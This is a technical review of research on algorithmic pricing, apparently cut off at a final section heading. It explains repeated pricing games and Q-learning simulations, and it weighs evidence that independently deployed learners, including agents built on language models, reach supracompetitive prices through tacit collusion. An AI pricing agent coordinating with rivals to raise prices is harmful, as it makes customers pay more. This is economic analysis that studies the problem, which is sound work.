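# Can independently deployed optimizers coordinate without anyone designing them to?

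## What coordination means in a market and how it is measured

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set prices. Airlines and hotels have relied on it for decades, and online marketplaces brought it to ordinary retail. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, cite an estimate that in 2015 algorithms helped price about a third of the roughly 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon. By 2021, more than 130 companies were selling pricing software.

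Much of the research on pricing software concerns optimizers, systems that adjust their actions to raise a score, which here is profit. The seller sets that goal, and the program learns by trial and error what prices to charge. When competing sellers each use such a program, each program's results depend on the prices the others set, even though nobody has connected them. Since at least 2008, researchers simulating such markets have found that prices can settle well above the level competition would produce. They still disagree about why this happens and whether to call it "collusion".

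"Coordination" is a more neutral word. It means any outcome that leaves the agents jointly better off than independent competition would, whatever caused it. Identifying coordination therefore requires a benchmark for independent competition, which economists calculate from a model.

### The repeated pricing game

In the standard model, a few firms each sell one product. In each period, called the stage game, the firms set their prices simultaneously, customers decide what to buy, and each firm collects its profit. In a repeated game, the same firms play the stage game again and again. Each firm sees what the others charged before, so its price today can affect what rivals charge tomorrow. A firm's discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values future profit. A dollar of profit one period from now is worth δ dollars to the firm today, and a dollar two periods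 from now is worth δ² dollars.

The competitive benchmark, or static Nash price, is the price at which no firm gains by changing its own price if firms set prices only once. It is usually above cost, because some customers prefer a particular firm's product and will pay a little more for it. The joint-monopoly price is the price a single owner of all the firms would set to maximize their combined profit. Any price above the competitive benchmark is called supracompetitive.

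The economist Joseph Harrington (2019) writes in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* that firms at the competitive benchmark "leave money on the table". All of them would earn more if they raised prices together, but a firm that raises its price alone loses customers and profit. Firms can get around this through explicit collusion, in which they talk and reach an agreement, or through tacit collusion, which *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes as the ability of a group of firms to coordinate without any explicit agreement. In tacit collusion, each firm keeps its price up because it expects rivals to retaliate if it cuts its price. Competition law mostly pursues explicit collusion, since courts look for an agreement.

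### A market with four sellers

Most of the experiments on algorithmic pricing share one model of demand, the logit model. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used it for the best-known simulations in the field, and later researchers kept it so that they could compare results. If firm i charges pᵢ, it sells the quantity

qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / [ Σⱼ exp((a − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ) ]

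where the sum runs over all the firms, including i. The quantity is a share of the customers. The number a stands for the quality of the products (the same for every firm here), and a₀ for the appeal of buying nothing. The number μ measures how different the products seem to customers. When μ is close to zero the products are near-perfect substitutes, and the cheapest seller takes almost everyone. With a unit cost of c, firm i earns a profit of πᵢ = (pᵢ − c)qᵢ per period.

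In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) used a version with four firms, each run by a language model, and set a = 2, a₀ = 0, c = 1 and μ = 0.25. At the static Nash price of 1.33, each firm serves about a quarter of the customers and earns 0.0815 per period, and fewer than 2 percent of customers buy nothing. At the joint-monopoly price of 2.05, each firm earns 0.2011, about two and a half times as much, and nearly 24 percent of customers buy nothing.

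The two prices differ because a firm acting alone loses a sale whenever a customer switches to a rival or leaves the market, while a single owner of all four firms loses one only when the customer leaves the market. In the logit model, the best margin above cost for a firm acting alone is μ divided by one minus its own share, which is 0.25/(1 − 0.246), or about 0.33. The best common margin for the single owner is μ divided by one minus the combined share, which is 0.25/0.237, or about 1.05.

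Researchers place an observed outcome between these benchmarks with the profit gain, which Calvano and colleagues define as

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the average profit per firm, πᴺ the profit at the Nash price and πᴹ the profit at the joint-monopoly price. A Δ of 0 is the competitive outcome and a Δ of 1 is full joint monopoly. If Lee's four firms earned 0.14 each, Δ would be (0.14 − 0.0815)/(0.2011 − 0.0815), or about 0.49.

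Δ allows comparison across markets with different costs and numbers of firms, but it can mislead. It measures profit, which falls once prices pass the monopoly level and customers start to leave. In this market Δ is about 0.42 whether all four firms charge 1.55 or 2.50. At 3.00 it is negative, although customers are paying far more than the competitive price. Lee therefore also reports an index built the same way from prices. Small values of Δ can mislead too. Calvano and colleagues let their algorithms choose among only 15 prices, which did not have to include the exact Nash price, and rounding the Nash price up to the next available one gave a Δ of about 0.12.

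### What keeps a high price up

Suppose all four firms charge 2.05. Lee notes that if one firm drops its price to 1.50 while its rivals stay put, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34, and each rival earns only 0.08. Using Lee's formula and parameters, we calculate that the undercutting firm does best at a price of about 1.60, where it serves 59 percent of customers and earns about 0.355, while each rival earns about 0.10. The four firms' combined profit then falls from 0.80 to 0.66.

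(The average profit in that period still gives a Δ of about 0.70. So a high Δ over a short stretch does not even establish that the firms are holding back from undercutting each other.)

If the game were played once, every firm would have this reason to cut, and 2.05 could not last. Repetition changes the sum, because rivals can respond. The simplest response to analyze is one economists call the grim trigger: after any undercut, the rivals go back to the Nash price and stay there forever. A firm that never undercuts earns πᴹ in every period, which is worth πᴹ/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that undercuts earns πᴰ = 0.355 once and πᴺ from then on, worth πᴰ + δπᴺ/(1 − δ). Holding the high price is at least as good when

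πᴹ/(1 − δ) ≥ πᴰ + δπᴺ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying through by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (πᴰ − πᴹ)/(πᴰ − πᴺ) = (0.355 − 0.201)/(0.355 − 0.0815) ≈ 0.56

This is the critical discount factor. The numerator is what the firm gains in the period when it undercuts, and the denominator is the drop in its profit once the punishment begins. At δ = 0.95, the value Calvano and colleagues gave their algorithms, holding the price is worth about 4.02 and undercutting about 1.90. At δ = 0.5, undercutting is worth more, at 0.44 compared with 0.40 for holding the price.

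A threshold of 0.56 is easy to meet. If a period is a day, a firm at the threshold values tomorrow's dollar at 56 cents, and few real businesses are that impatient. The threshold is lower with fewer sellers, and Calvano and colleagues put it at about 0.4 for the two-firm version of the market. The threat is also believable, because once everyone else is charging the Nash price, no firm can do better than to charge it too. The punishment doesn't have to last forever, as long as the firm expects to lose more later than it gains now. Harrington mentions a short spell of very low prices followed by a return to the old level.

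Nothing in the argument singles out 2.05, though. The same calculation works for any common price between the two benchmarks.

| Price all four firms charge | Profit per firm | Δ | Best undercut | Undercutter's profit | Lowest δ that sustains the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.121 | 0.33 | 1.38 | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| 1.70 | 0.163 | 0.68 | 1.45 | 0.203 | 0.33 |
| 2.05 | 0.201 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.355 | 0.56 |

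*Own calculation from Lee's parameters, with a permanent return to the Nash price as the punishment.*

Firms with a δ of 0.6 could sustain any of these prices, or anything in between. They could also charge 1.33 forever, since repeating the competitive outcome is always an equilibrium. The general result is known as the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong form of it. If the players are patient enough, any set of payoffs that the game allows, and that gives each player more than the others could hold it down to, can arise in an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. (With three or more players the proof needs a technical condition on the range of possible payoffs.)

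Patience therefore makes high prices possible, but it does not determine which of the many equilibria the firms reach. Cartel members settle on one by talking. Separately deployed algorithms do not talk to each other, so if they reach a high price, the explanation must lie in how they learn, where they start or what their designers gave them in common.

### Two definitions of algorithmic collusion

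Harrington defines collusion as firms' use of strategies, such as the grim trigger, that reward a firm for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punish it for departing from it. This definition requires a causal link between what a firm charges now and what its rivals charge later, so high prices alone are not enough. Harrington gives the example of firms that lobby a government to set a minimum price above the competitive level. Customers pay too much, but the firms are not colluding, because none of them is keeping its price up for fear of what the others will do next.

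Calvano and colleagues take the same view, and add a practical reason. A firm would probably soon replace software that earns high profits only because it has failed to notice a profitable price cut, and a competition authority would have little to worry about. Their example is the 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which algorithms raised prices by holding back output. The algorithms did this even when they had no memory of past play and placed no weight on future profits, and so could not punish a rival. The cut in output was larger in those runs, which points to a failure of learning rather than a strategy.

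The rival definition comes from a 2024 preprint by Abada, Lambin, Meylahn and the same Harrington. They thought it premature to define algorithmic collusion precisely, so they defined it broadly, as learning algorithms producing supracompetitive outcomes without being designed by humans to do so. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) adopts this wording, as do Bichler and colleagues, who add that the outcomes should persist. Abada and co-authors argue for focusing on harm in another 2024 paper, quoted by Bichler and colleagues, on the grounds that high prices hurt consumers whatever pricing rule or learning method lies behind them.

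Each definition covers cases that the other excludes. If a programmer writes a grim trigger into each firm's software by hand, the result is collusion under the 2019 definition but not under the 2024 one, because a human designed it. The reverse case is more common in research. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, a 2024 paper on a two-firm market, each firm treats its competitor's price as an external condition. The model leaves no channel for explicit or tacit collusion, yet prices repeatedly reach collusive levels. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) reports a similar result for an even simpler method that involves no threats, in which each firm estimates demand from its data with a faulty model and then charges the best price according to that estimate. Both results are algorithmic collusion under the 2024 definition but not the 2019 one.

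Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, identifies collusion in a third way, by how many of the parties are responsible for the outcome. In the note's model, one seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution and never reacts, while the other learns the most profitable reply. Both earn far more than they would under competition. Hartline calls this outcome non-competitive but not collusive, since collusion needs at least two willing parties and the second seller is doing only what any good pricing algorithm should. The argument is persuasive about blame, but customers still pay the higher prices. Hartline accepts that keeping prices competitive would mean regulating sellers like the first one too, whether they are manipulating the market or just pricing naively.

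What an experiment has to show depends on how collusion is defined. A simulation that ends with a Δ of 0.8 is evidence of algorithmic collusion in the broad sense if it is clear that nobody built the outcome in. To show collusion in Harrington's original sense, researchers also have to learn what would happen after a price cut that the algorithms do not normally make. They can test this directly by forcing one algorithm to undercut the others and observing how the others respond.

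The two kinds of high price should also respond differently when a firm with better software enters the market. If retaliation sustains the price, the newcomer will find undercutting unprofitable, and the high price can survive. If the price is high only because the algorithms learned badly, the newcomer can undercut them and keep the profit, so a single such firm may be enough to bring the price down.

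## Simulations in which separate learning algorithms raise prices

Calvano and colleagues ran this test on pairs of algorithms that had learned to set prices by trial and error, instructed only to earn profit. The algorithms used Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in his 1989 doctoral thesis. Real pricing software is probably more elaborate, but economists chose Q-learning because it has few settings, each with a clear economic meaning, and because they can see what a trained algorithm would do in any situation.

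### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table with a row for each situation it can face and a column for each action it can take. In these simulations, each algorithm chose among 15 prices and had a one-period memory, so a situation was the pair of prices the two firms had just charged. The table therefore had 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run value of charging that column's price in that row's situation. This value is the current period's profit plus the discounted profit of all later periods, assuming the algorithm makes the best choices from then on.

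The first estimates are crude, and the algorithm corrects one cell per period. If it charges price p in situation s, earns a profit of π and finds itself in situation s′, it updates the cell for s and p as follows:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ maxₚ′ Q(s′, p′)]

The term in square brackets is the new evidence, which is the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the price with the highest estimate in the next situation. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new evidence gets relative to the old estimate. For example, let a cell's value be 5.60, with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. If the firm earns 0.32 and the highest value in the next row is 5.80, the new evidence is 0.32 + 0.95 × 5.80 = 5.83, and the cell's value becomes 0.85 × 5.60 + 0.15 × 5.83, or about 5.63.

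An algorithm that always picked the highest value in the current row would never find out whether its low estimates were wrong, so it has to explore by trying actions that do not currently look best. Calvano and colleagues had each algorithm pick a price at random with probability εₜ = exp(−βt) in period t, and otherwise pick the price with the highest value. Every price is therefore random at the start. In their main example, β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, and the algorithm still picks at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2 percent of the time after a million.

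Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that, under certain conditions, a single learner's table converges to the true values, so the algorithm ends up with the best possible policy. The proof needs an environment that stays the same, in which a given price in a given situation always has the same chances of leading to each result. A second learner breaks that condition. What firm A earns by charging 1.80 depends on how firm B reacts, and B's reactions change as B learns and explores. A's table then partly reflects behavior that B has already dropped, and when A adjusts, B's table goes out of date too. No theorem rules out that the two will keep adjusting to each other forever, or that they will settle on strategies that are not the best replies to each other, so the only way to find out is to run the simulation and check.

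### Two algorithms in one market

Calvano and colleagues used the two-firm version of the logit market, with δ = 0.95. The competitive price in this market is about 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price is about 1.93. The algorithms chose from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the joint-monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues tried 100 values of α and 100 of β, and for every combination they ran 1,000 sessions, each with a new pair of algorithms. A session ended when neither algorithm's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 consecutive periods.

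Nearly all the sessions finished. Average Δ at the end was between 0.70 and 0.90 across the whole range of settings, so the result does not depend on a particular choice of α or β. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but seldom as high as the monopoly price.

The rest of the analysis focuses on one combination (α = 0.15, β = 4 × 10⁻⁶), where the average Δ over 1,000 sessions was 0.85. In 28 percent of the sessions, the two algorithms settled on the same constant price, and in another 37 percent they settled on different constant prices. The remaining sessions ended in price cycles, mostly of two periods. The programs and conditions were identical in every session, so these differences came from the algorithms' random exploration.

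To check how well the algorithms had learned, the researchers froze one algorithm's final strategy, calculated the most profitable reply to it, and compared that reply with what the other algorithm did. In 50.5 percent of sessions, both algorithms were playing a best reply at the prices they had reached, which makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Across all sessions, the average algorithm earned only 0.2 percent less than the long-run profit it could have attained. The algorithms did worse in situations they no longer visited, and their strategies were very rarely optimal in every situation.

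### The forced price cut

To see more directly why an algorithm keeps its price up, Calvano and colleagues took each pair that had finished learning and forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other algorithm kept following its learned strategy, and the first went back to its own in the next period.

In sessions where both firms had been charging 1.78, after the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other lowered its own by about 13 percent in the next period, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the cut. The overridden algorithm also charged a low price in that period, although its rival's last price was still high. Both then raised their prices, in most cases returning to the old level within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the undercutting firm's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average. Across all starting prices and sizes of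 cut, undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

This is a reward-punishment strategy, as Harrington's definition of collusion requires, but it is milder than the grim trigger, which never appeared in the simulations. Calvano and colleagues attribute that absence to exploration. Sooner or later one algorithm tries a low price at random, and two algorithms using grim triggers would then be stuck at low prices until more random moves happened to free them, so only strategies that can restart cooperation survive a long period of random experiments.

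The algorithms' responses to small price cuts look more like punishment than a stable system returning to its resting point. After a small cut, both algorithms set even lower prices in the next period before their prices recovered, which would be odd for a system that was simply settling down. Harsher punishment was also correlated with higher profit across the different values of α and β, with a coefficient of 0.76.

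Two control experiments removed the conditions that retaliation needs. In the first, the researchers made the algorithms less patient by lowering δ. Δ fell to 0.16 at δ = 0.35, not much more than the 0.12 that rounding to the available prices can produce by itself. At still lower values of δ, Δ rose slightly, which the researchers attributed to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning. In the second experiment, they removed the algorithms' memory, so that neither could react to what the other had charged. Again the gain was only slightly larger than rounding would explain. These controls distinguish the study from Waltman and Kaymak's, where high prices did not depend on retaliation.

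### Changing the market

Economists expect collusion to become harder with more firms, unequal costs or unpredictable demand. Calvano and colleagues varied these conditions one at a time.

| Market | Average Δ |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| Second firm's cost is half the first's | 0.76 |
| Second firm's cost is a quarter of the first's | 0.71 |
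| Random demand, smaller shocks | 0.80 |
| Random demand, larger shocks | 0.70 |
| 100 available prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| A further firm enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

*Results from Calvano and colleagues, with learning settings as in their main example.*

Part of the drop with three and four firms comes from the learning method. A third firm enlarges the table from 3,375 cells to about 50,000, and a fourth to more than 750,000, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When the researchers allowed more exploration, Δ with three firms rose to about 0.75. People in laboratory markets find it harder than the algorithms do to collude in larger groups. Early experiments often produced tacit collusion with two sellers but almost never with four, although in some later ones groups of three or four people colluded about as successfully as the algorithms.

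Unequal costs weakened coordination less than theory suggests. The algorithms split the gains in favor of the less efficient firm, which by itself lowers combined profit, because the most profitable arrangement would shift sales to the lower-cost firm. Random entry weakened coordination the most. Fewer than 10 percent of those sessions reached an equilibrium, punishments were weak, and a fair share of price cuts were profitable.

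In real markets, a firm's costs can change without its rivals knowing, an important feature that the table leaves out. When a rival cuts its price, a firm may be unable to tell whether the rival's costs have fallen or the rival is undercutting it, so it doesn't know whether to retaliate. Calvano and colleagues named this as a possible obstacle to collusion but had not yet studied it.

### When firms take turns

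In the simulations so far, both firms set their prices simultaneously. Real sellers more often react to a price already on display. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) had two Q-learning algorithms take turns setting prices. Because the products were identical, the cheaper seller took the whole market. Each algorithm looked only at its rival's current price, so its Q-table was far smaller.

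With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark, and 241 of those were at the joint-monopoly price. Klein applied the forced price cut to those 241 runs. The cut set off a short price war, after which the price jumped back to the monopoly level. The firm that cut its price lost money overall.

With 25 possible prices, however, almost no run ended in an equilibrium. Most settled into a cycle in which the firms undercut each other in small steps until one firm, always the same one, jumped back to a higher price. That firm bore the cost of resetting the price, while the other profited from it. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but at least one of the two algorithms could have earned more with a different strategy. This is a serious limit on the result because real sellers can choose among hundreds of prices,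 although Calvano and colleagues still found a Δ of 0.70 with 100 prices and simultaneous moves.

### The objection from speed and synchronization

The most detailed criticism of this research is *Artificial Collusion* (2022), in which den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel reduced the game to two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one, so that they could list every strategy. With one period of memory, each firm has 16 strategies, and only three of the 256 pairs can be equilibria. Either both firms always charge the low price, both use the grim trigger, or both use win-stay-lose-shift, which charges the high price if the two firms' last prices matched and the low price if they differed.

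The second and third pairs are collusive, and neither is an equilibrium at the start of learning. A rival that picks most of its prices at random cannot reward or punish the other algorithm, so the best reply is the price that earns most against random prices. With two prices and δ = 0.95, the grim trigger becomes an equilibrium only once the chance of a random price falls below about 52 percent, and win-stay-lose-shift only below 29 percent. In a run with β = 10⁻⁴, the chance fell below these thresholds after 6,633 and 12,308 periods. Even then, both algorithms have to try the high price together by chance, more than once and at nearly the same time, before it has the higher value in their tables. Raising β to shorten the wait also made collusion rarer.

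Slow learning matters because firms discount future profits. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that at a discount factor of δ = 0.95, profits earned after the first 165 periods add less than 0.1 percent to the total value of a firm's profits. The algorithms in the 15-price market needed between 400,000 and several million periods to finish learning. They chose prices at random in more than 164 of the first 165 periods, so any early gain depends on which prices the researchers made available. Most of those prices were above the competitive level, and two firms choosing among them at random earn 0.280 each per period, compared with 0.223 under competition. If the available prices were centered on the competitive price, firms choosing at random would earn 22 percent less than under competition.

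The paper also questions whether a firm would pick this algorithm at all. It tests the algorithm against Exp3, a standard method that keeps no record of the rival's prices and more often charges the prices that have earned the most so far. Exp3 limits a firm's regret, meaning how much more the firm would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. The test used the 15-price market with δ = 0.9999, a reasonable value for a firm that changes its prices daily. Two Q-learning algorithms each achieved a profit gain of 0.49, measured this time over the whole period that matters to the firm rather than only at the end. When one firm switched to Exp3, its gain rose to 0.62 and its rival's fell to 0.26.

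Finally, the two firms in the simulations start on the same day with the same algorithm, the same α and β, the same list of prices and the same initial table. A firm could not fill in that table without already knowing the demand for its product. The version of *Artificial Collusion* published in *Management Science* in June 2026 concludes that so much synchronization "suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement". It argues that competition authorities should worry about software that carries out a cartel's agreement or is written with collusion in mind, and that they have no reason yet to be overly suspicious of other pricing algorithms.

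### How much of the objection holds

Den Boer and colleagues also dispute the forced price cut as evidence. They construct a pair of strategies that is not an equilibrium but still produces the full pattern: a cut, a low price from both firms, a return to the high price, and a loss for the firm that cut. One firm punishes undercutting and the other never does, so the first could undercut forever without being punished. The example is correct, and it shows that researchers should force the cut on each firm in turn and look at individual sessions as well as averages.

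It does less harm to the original study, because that study did not rely on the price pattern alone. Calvano and colleagues calculated that in half of the main sessions neither algorithm could do better with any other strategy, and the average Δ in those sessions was 0.85. When prices are that far above the competitive level, undercutting can be unprofitable only because of how the rival reacts, so those sessions are good evidence of tacit collusion. The other half is less clear. In the two-price market, only about 43 percent of runs ended in one of the two collusive equilibria, yet both firms were charging the high price about 75 percent of the time. Some of the high prices must have another source, and faulty learning is a likely one. For example, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, found that algorithms that give no weight to future profit set competitive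 prices if they also calculate what their other prices would have earned.

On speed, the figure of 165 periods overstates the case because it follows from δ = 0.95. A seller with that δ that changes its price every two minutes would care about almost nothing beyond the next five or six hours. A real firm would still value profits several years away, so its δ for such short periods would be very close to 1. But Q-learning performs badly when δ is that high. Den Boer and colleagues found that Δ then falls, and that the collusive equilibria disappear in the two-price market.

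The algorithms also learn slowly. Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, notes that 850,000 periods, a typical learning time in the 15-price market, would take more than three years at 30 price changes an hour, the most that Amazon's interface for sellers allowed. At the exploration rate behind that figure, the firm would still be choosing more than a third of its prices at random after four and a half months, which a manager would probably not accept.

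Calvano and colleagues anticipated the problem. Profits begin to rise long before learning is complete, though only modestly at first, and firms could train their algorithms in a simulated market before using them. To see how much of that training would carry over, the researchers split up pairs that had finished learning and matched the algorithms with new partners. Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so the algorithms had mostly learned to coordinate with one particular partner. They then adapted to the new one in less than a tenth of the original time, and ended at a somewhat lower Δ than with their original partners. Den Boer and colleagues reply that a firm can't learn its customers' demand in a simulation, and that even a tenth of the original time is far too long. The first objection is stronger, because a firm needs to know its real market to simulate it accurately.

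The remaining answer to the objection about speed is that other algorithms learn faster. Q-learning is slow because it updates one table cell at a time, so what it learns about a price of 1.80 doesn't change its estimate for 1.81. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which applies what it learns about one price to similar prices. Den Boer and colleagues themselves list several studies, including Hettich's, that report collusive outcomes with these more advanced methods. But Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2025) trained learning agents in markets where the lowest price wins, as in public auctions, and found that these markets are generally resistant to coordination that nobody has designed. The objection therefore applies to table-based Q-learning that starts untrained in a live market. It is much weaker for software that learns quickly, and it doesn't apply to agents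 that need no training in the market, such as those built on language models.

The objection from synchronization is partly right. The algorithms don't need identical settings. Klein obtained similar results when the two algorithms had different learning rates, and in the simultaneous game Δ stayed above 0.70 with several other ways of filling in the initial table. Two firms that buy the same pricing product would also share settings without any agreement. It is less clear how much the results depend on both firms using the same kind of algorithm. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that coordination may be easier between programs of the same class and left mixed pairs to later research. *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which it is an equilibrium for one firm to choose a learning algorithm and the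 other a simple fixed rule, so a market with different kinds of software can be stable too.

The result with Exp3 still stands. Calvano and colleagues say that a Q-learning algorithm leaves a clever rival little to exploit once it has *finished* learning, but it could still lose a lot of money while it is learning, and a firm has to go through that stage first. Den Boer and colleagues expect that someone could build a program that learns to collude and also performs well. They ask anyone who claims to have found one to show that it holds up against reasonable competing software, or else explain why a firm would use it anyway.

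## Why separate learners can reach high prices without threats

Retaliation explains only part of the high prices in the simulations, since half of Calvano and colleagues' main sessions did not end in an equilibrium and prices were high in those too. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained pairs of learners under a somewhat different procedure and found that the best departure from the learned prices would have raised profit by 17.5 percent on average.

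Researchers look for other causes mainly by studying algorithms without memory. If their prices still rise, punishment cannot be the reason.

### Estimates that rise and fall together

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found one such cause in the prisoner's dilemma. In this two-player game, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate. In their version, each player has two dollars and decides whether to put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. A player who defects keeps the two dollars and still takes half the pool. With g = 1.8, the payoffs are as follows:

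| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A 3.6, B 3.6 | A 1.8, B 3.8 |
| **A defects** | A 3.8, B 1.8 | A 2.0, B 2.0 |

For two sellers, cooperating corresponds to charging a high price and defecting to undercutting.

Whatever B does, A earns 0.20 more by defecting, so two competent learners should end up defecting. Banchio and Mantegazza gave each player a Q-learning algorithm with no memory, whose table has two cells, one per action. With an exploration rate of 10 percent, the algorithm plays the action it currently favors 95 percent of the time. It updates only the cell for the action it just played. The algorithms learned to defect at low values of g, but at high values, including 1.8, they cooperated most of the time, with short bursts of defection.

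Those bursts show what brings cooperation back. Suppose both algorithms favor cooperation and value it at 35.1, the value of an average payoff of 3.51 per period at a discount factor of 0.9. Each tries defecting about once in 20 periods and usually earns 3.8, so its estimate for defection rises and eventually passes 35.1. If this happens to A first, A starts to defect. B then earns 1.8 from cooperating instead of 3.6, so its estimate for cooperation falls and it soon defects too.

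Now both earn 2.0, and at a learning rate of 0.05 each period lowers their estimates for defection by almost 0.08. They now cooperate only once in 20 periods, so their estimates for cooperation barely move and still reflect the time when both were cooperating. Within a few periods cooperation has the higher estimate again. Both algorithms return to it at nearly the same time, so neither cooperates alone long enough for the low payoff to reduce its estimate for cooperation much.

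Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The two algorithms experiment independently, but each one's payoffs depend on what both do, so their estimates move together. To find out when coupling can last, they approximated the learning process in continuous time and assumed that both players start with the same estimates. Cooperation can then persist only if the exploration rate ε satisfies

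ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

The limit on ε is about 0.67 at g = 1.8 and about 0.18 at g = 1.2. Researchers usually set ε at 0.1 or lower. At ε = 0.1, the paper's formula implies that players who settle into the cooperative pattern favor cooperation about 99 percent of the time at g = 1.8 and 86 percent at g = 1.2. Some starting estimates lead to permanent defection instead. If the players start with different estimates, the process becomes chaotic, but its long-run averages look similar.

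This happens because the algorithm updates its estimate for the favored action 19 times as often as its estimate for the other. If it instead updated both estimates in every period, using what each action would have earned against the rival's actual move, it would settle on defection. Defecting earns 0.20 more against either move, and both updates include the same discounted future value, so the difference between the estimates would approach 0.20 no matter what the rival did.

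Banchio and Mantegazza prove that in any game where each player has a dominant strategy, an action that is best whatever the others do, a learner that updates all its actions at the same rate learns its dominant strategy. This holds even if its opponents use other algorithms, as long as every player keeps exploring a little. If all the players learn this way, a similar result holds for games that can be solved by repeatedly eliminating inferior actions, which include some pricing games. A firm could also equalize the rates by choosing its prices at random forever, but then it could never use what it learned to set prices.

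### Too little exploration and experiments that coincide

The exploration rate matters in other accounts too. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied algorithms that operate batteries in an electricity market and quickly learn to make decisions that look collusive. They argue that imperfect exploration could be the cause, rather than great sophistication, because an algorithm that experiments too little can miss a more profitable action. According to a 2021 review, also titled *Algorithmic Collusion*, an earlier version of the study found that prices fell when more firms took part and when the researchers biased exploration toward competitive actions. Abada and Lambin conclude that a regulator could restore good outcomes by intervening while the algorithms are still learning.

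However, more exploration doesn't always prevent cooperation. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which each algorithm remembers the last period and explores at a constant rate. The algorithms never settled on one pair of strategies, but under some conditions they spent most of their time in cooperative pairs. They tend to keep a pair longer when the best action's estimated value is far ahead of the alternative's, because chance is less likely to reverse a large lead. This cooperation depends on memory, though, because it rests on win-stay-lose-shift, a strategy that reacts to the rival's last move.

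Firms may also have little reason to make their algorithms explore enough to prevent collusion. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) analyzes a game in which players choose how much their own Q-learning algorithms explore, and proves that every Nash equilibrium is collusive. Extra exploration lets a player take advantage of a cooperating rival, which weakens the collusion but does not end it. The proof applies only when all players use Q-learning.

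Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, describe a different problem, in which both firms experiment but do so at the same time. In their main simulation, production costs nothing and each firm sells

0.48 − 0.9 × (own price) + 0.6 × (rival's price)

The competitive price is 0.40 and the joint-monopoly price is 0.80. Each firm's software searches for the price that earns the most without taking the rival's price into account, as if the firm were alone in the market.

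The software is an upper confidence bound algorithm. In its basic form, it gives each price a score equal to the average profit the price has earned plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of periods so far and n is the number of times the firm has charged that price. It then charges the price with the highest score. The bonus is larger for prices the firm has charged less often, so the algorithm returns to them. Only tie-breaking is random, so two copies with the same past results will choose the same price unless scores tie.

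Hansen and colleagues ran the algorithms for two million periods and varied the amount of random noise in profits. The typical long-run price was statistically indistinguishable from 0.40 when there was a lot of noise and from 0.80 when there was very little. In the low-noise case, the two firms' prices also moved together.

Under the demand formula, a firm that raises its price by 0.10 sees its sales fall by 0.09 if its rival's price stays the same, but by only 0.03 if the rival raises its price by 0.10 at the same time. Software that ignores the rival's price attributes the smaller loss to its own price increase, and so underestimates how sensitive customers are to price. When the two prices always match, the firm appears to sell 0.48 − 0.3p, where p is its own price. With that demand, the most profitable price is 0.80, which is the joint-monopoly price.

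Hansen and colleagues prove that, with two prices and no noise, the firms charge identical prices from the third period onward and the share of periods at the low price shrinks to zero. Each firm could earn more by undercutting the other, but neither observes this because their prices match.

Noise breaks the link because it makes the two firms see different results and experiment at different times. Random exploration breaks it too. When both firms used a simpler algorithm that picked a price at random 1 percent of the time, prices were competitive at every level of noise.

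One percent is enough here, even though spontaneous coupling survives 10 percent. A likely reason is that the simpler algorithm's estimate for each price is the average of all the profits it has earned at that price, so it updates a neglected price rarely but in large steps. This brings the learning rates closer together. Q-learning with a fixed α uses the same proportional step size for every price.

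### Learning from prices the firm did not charge

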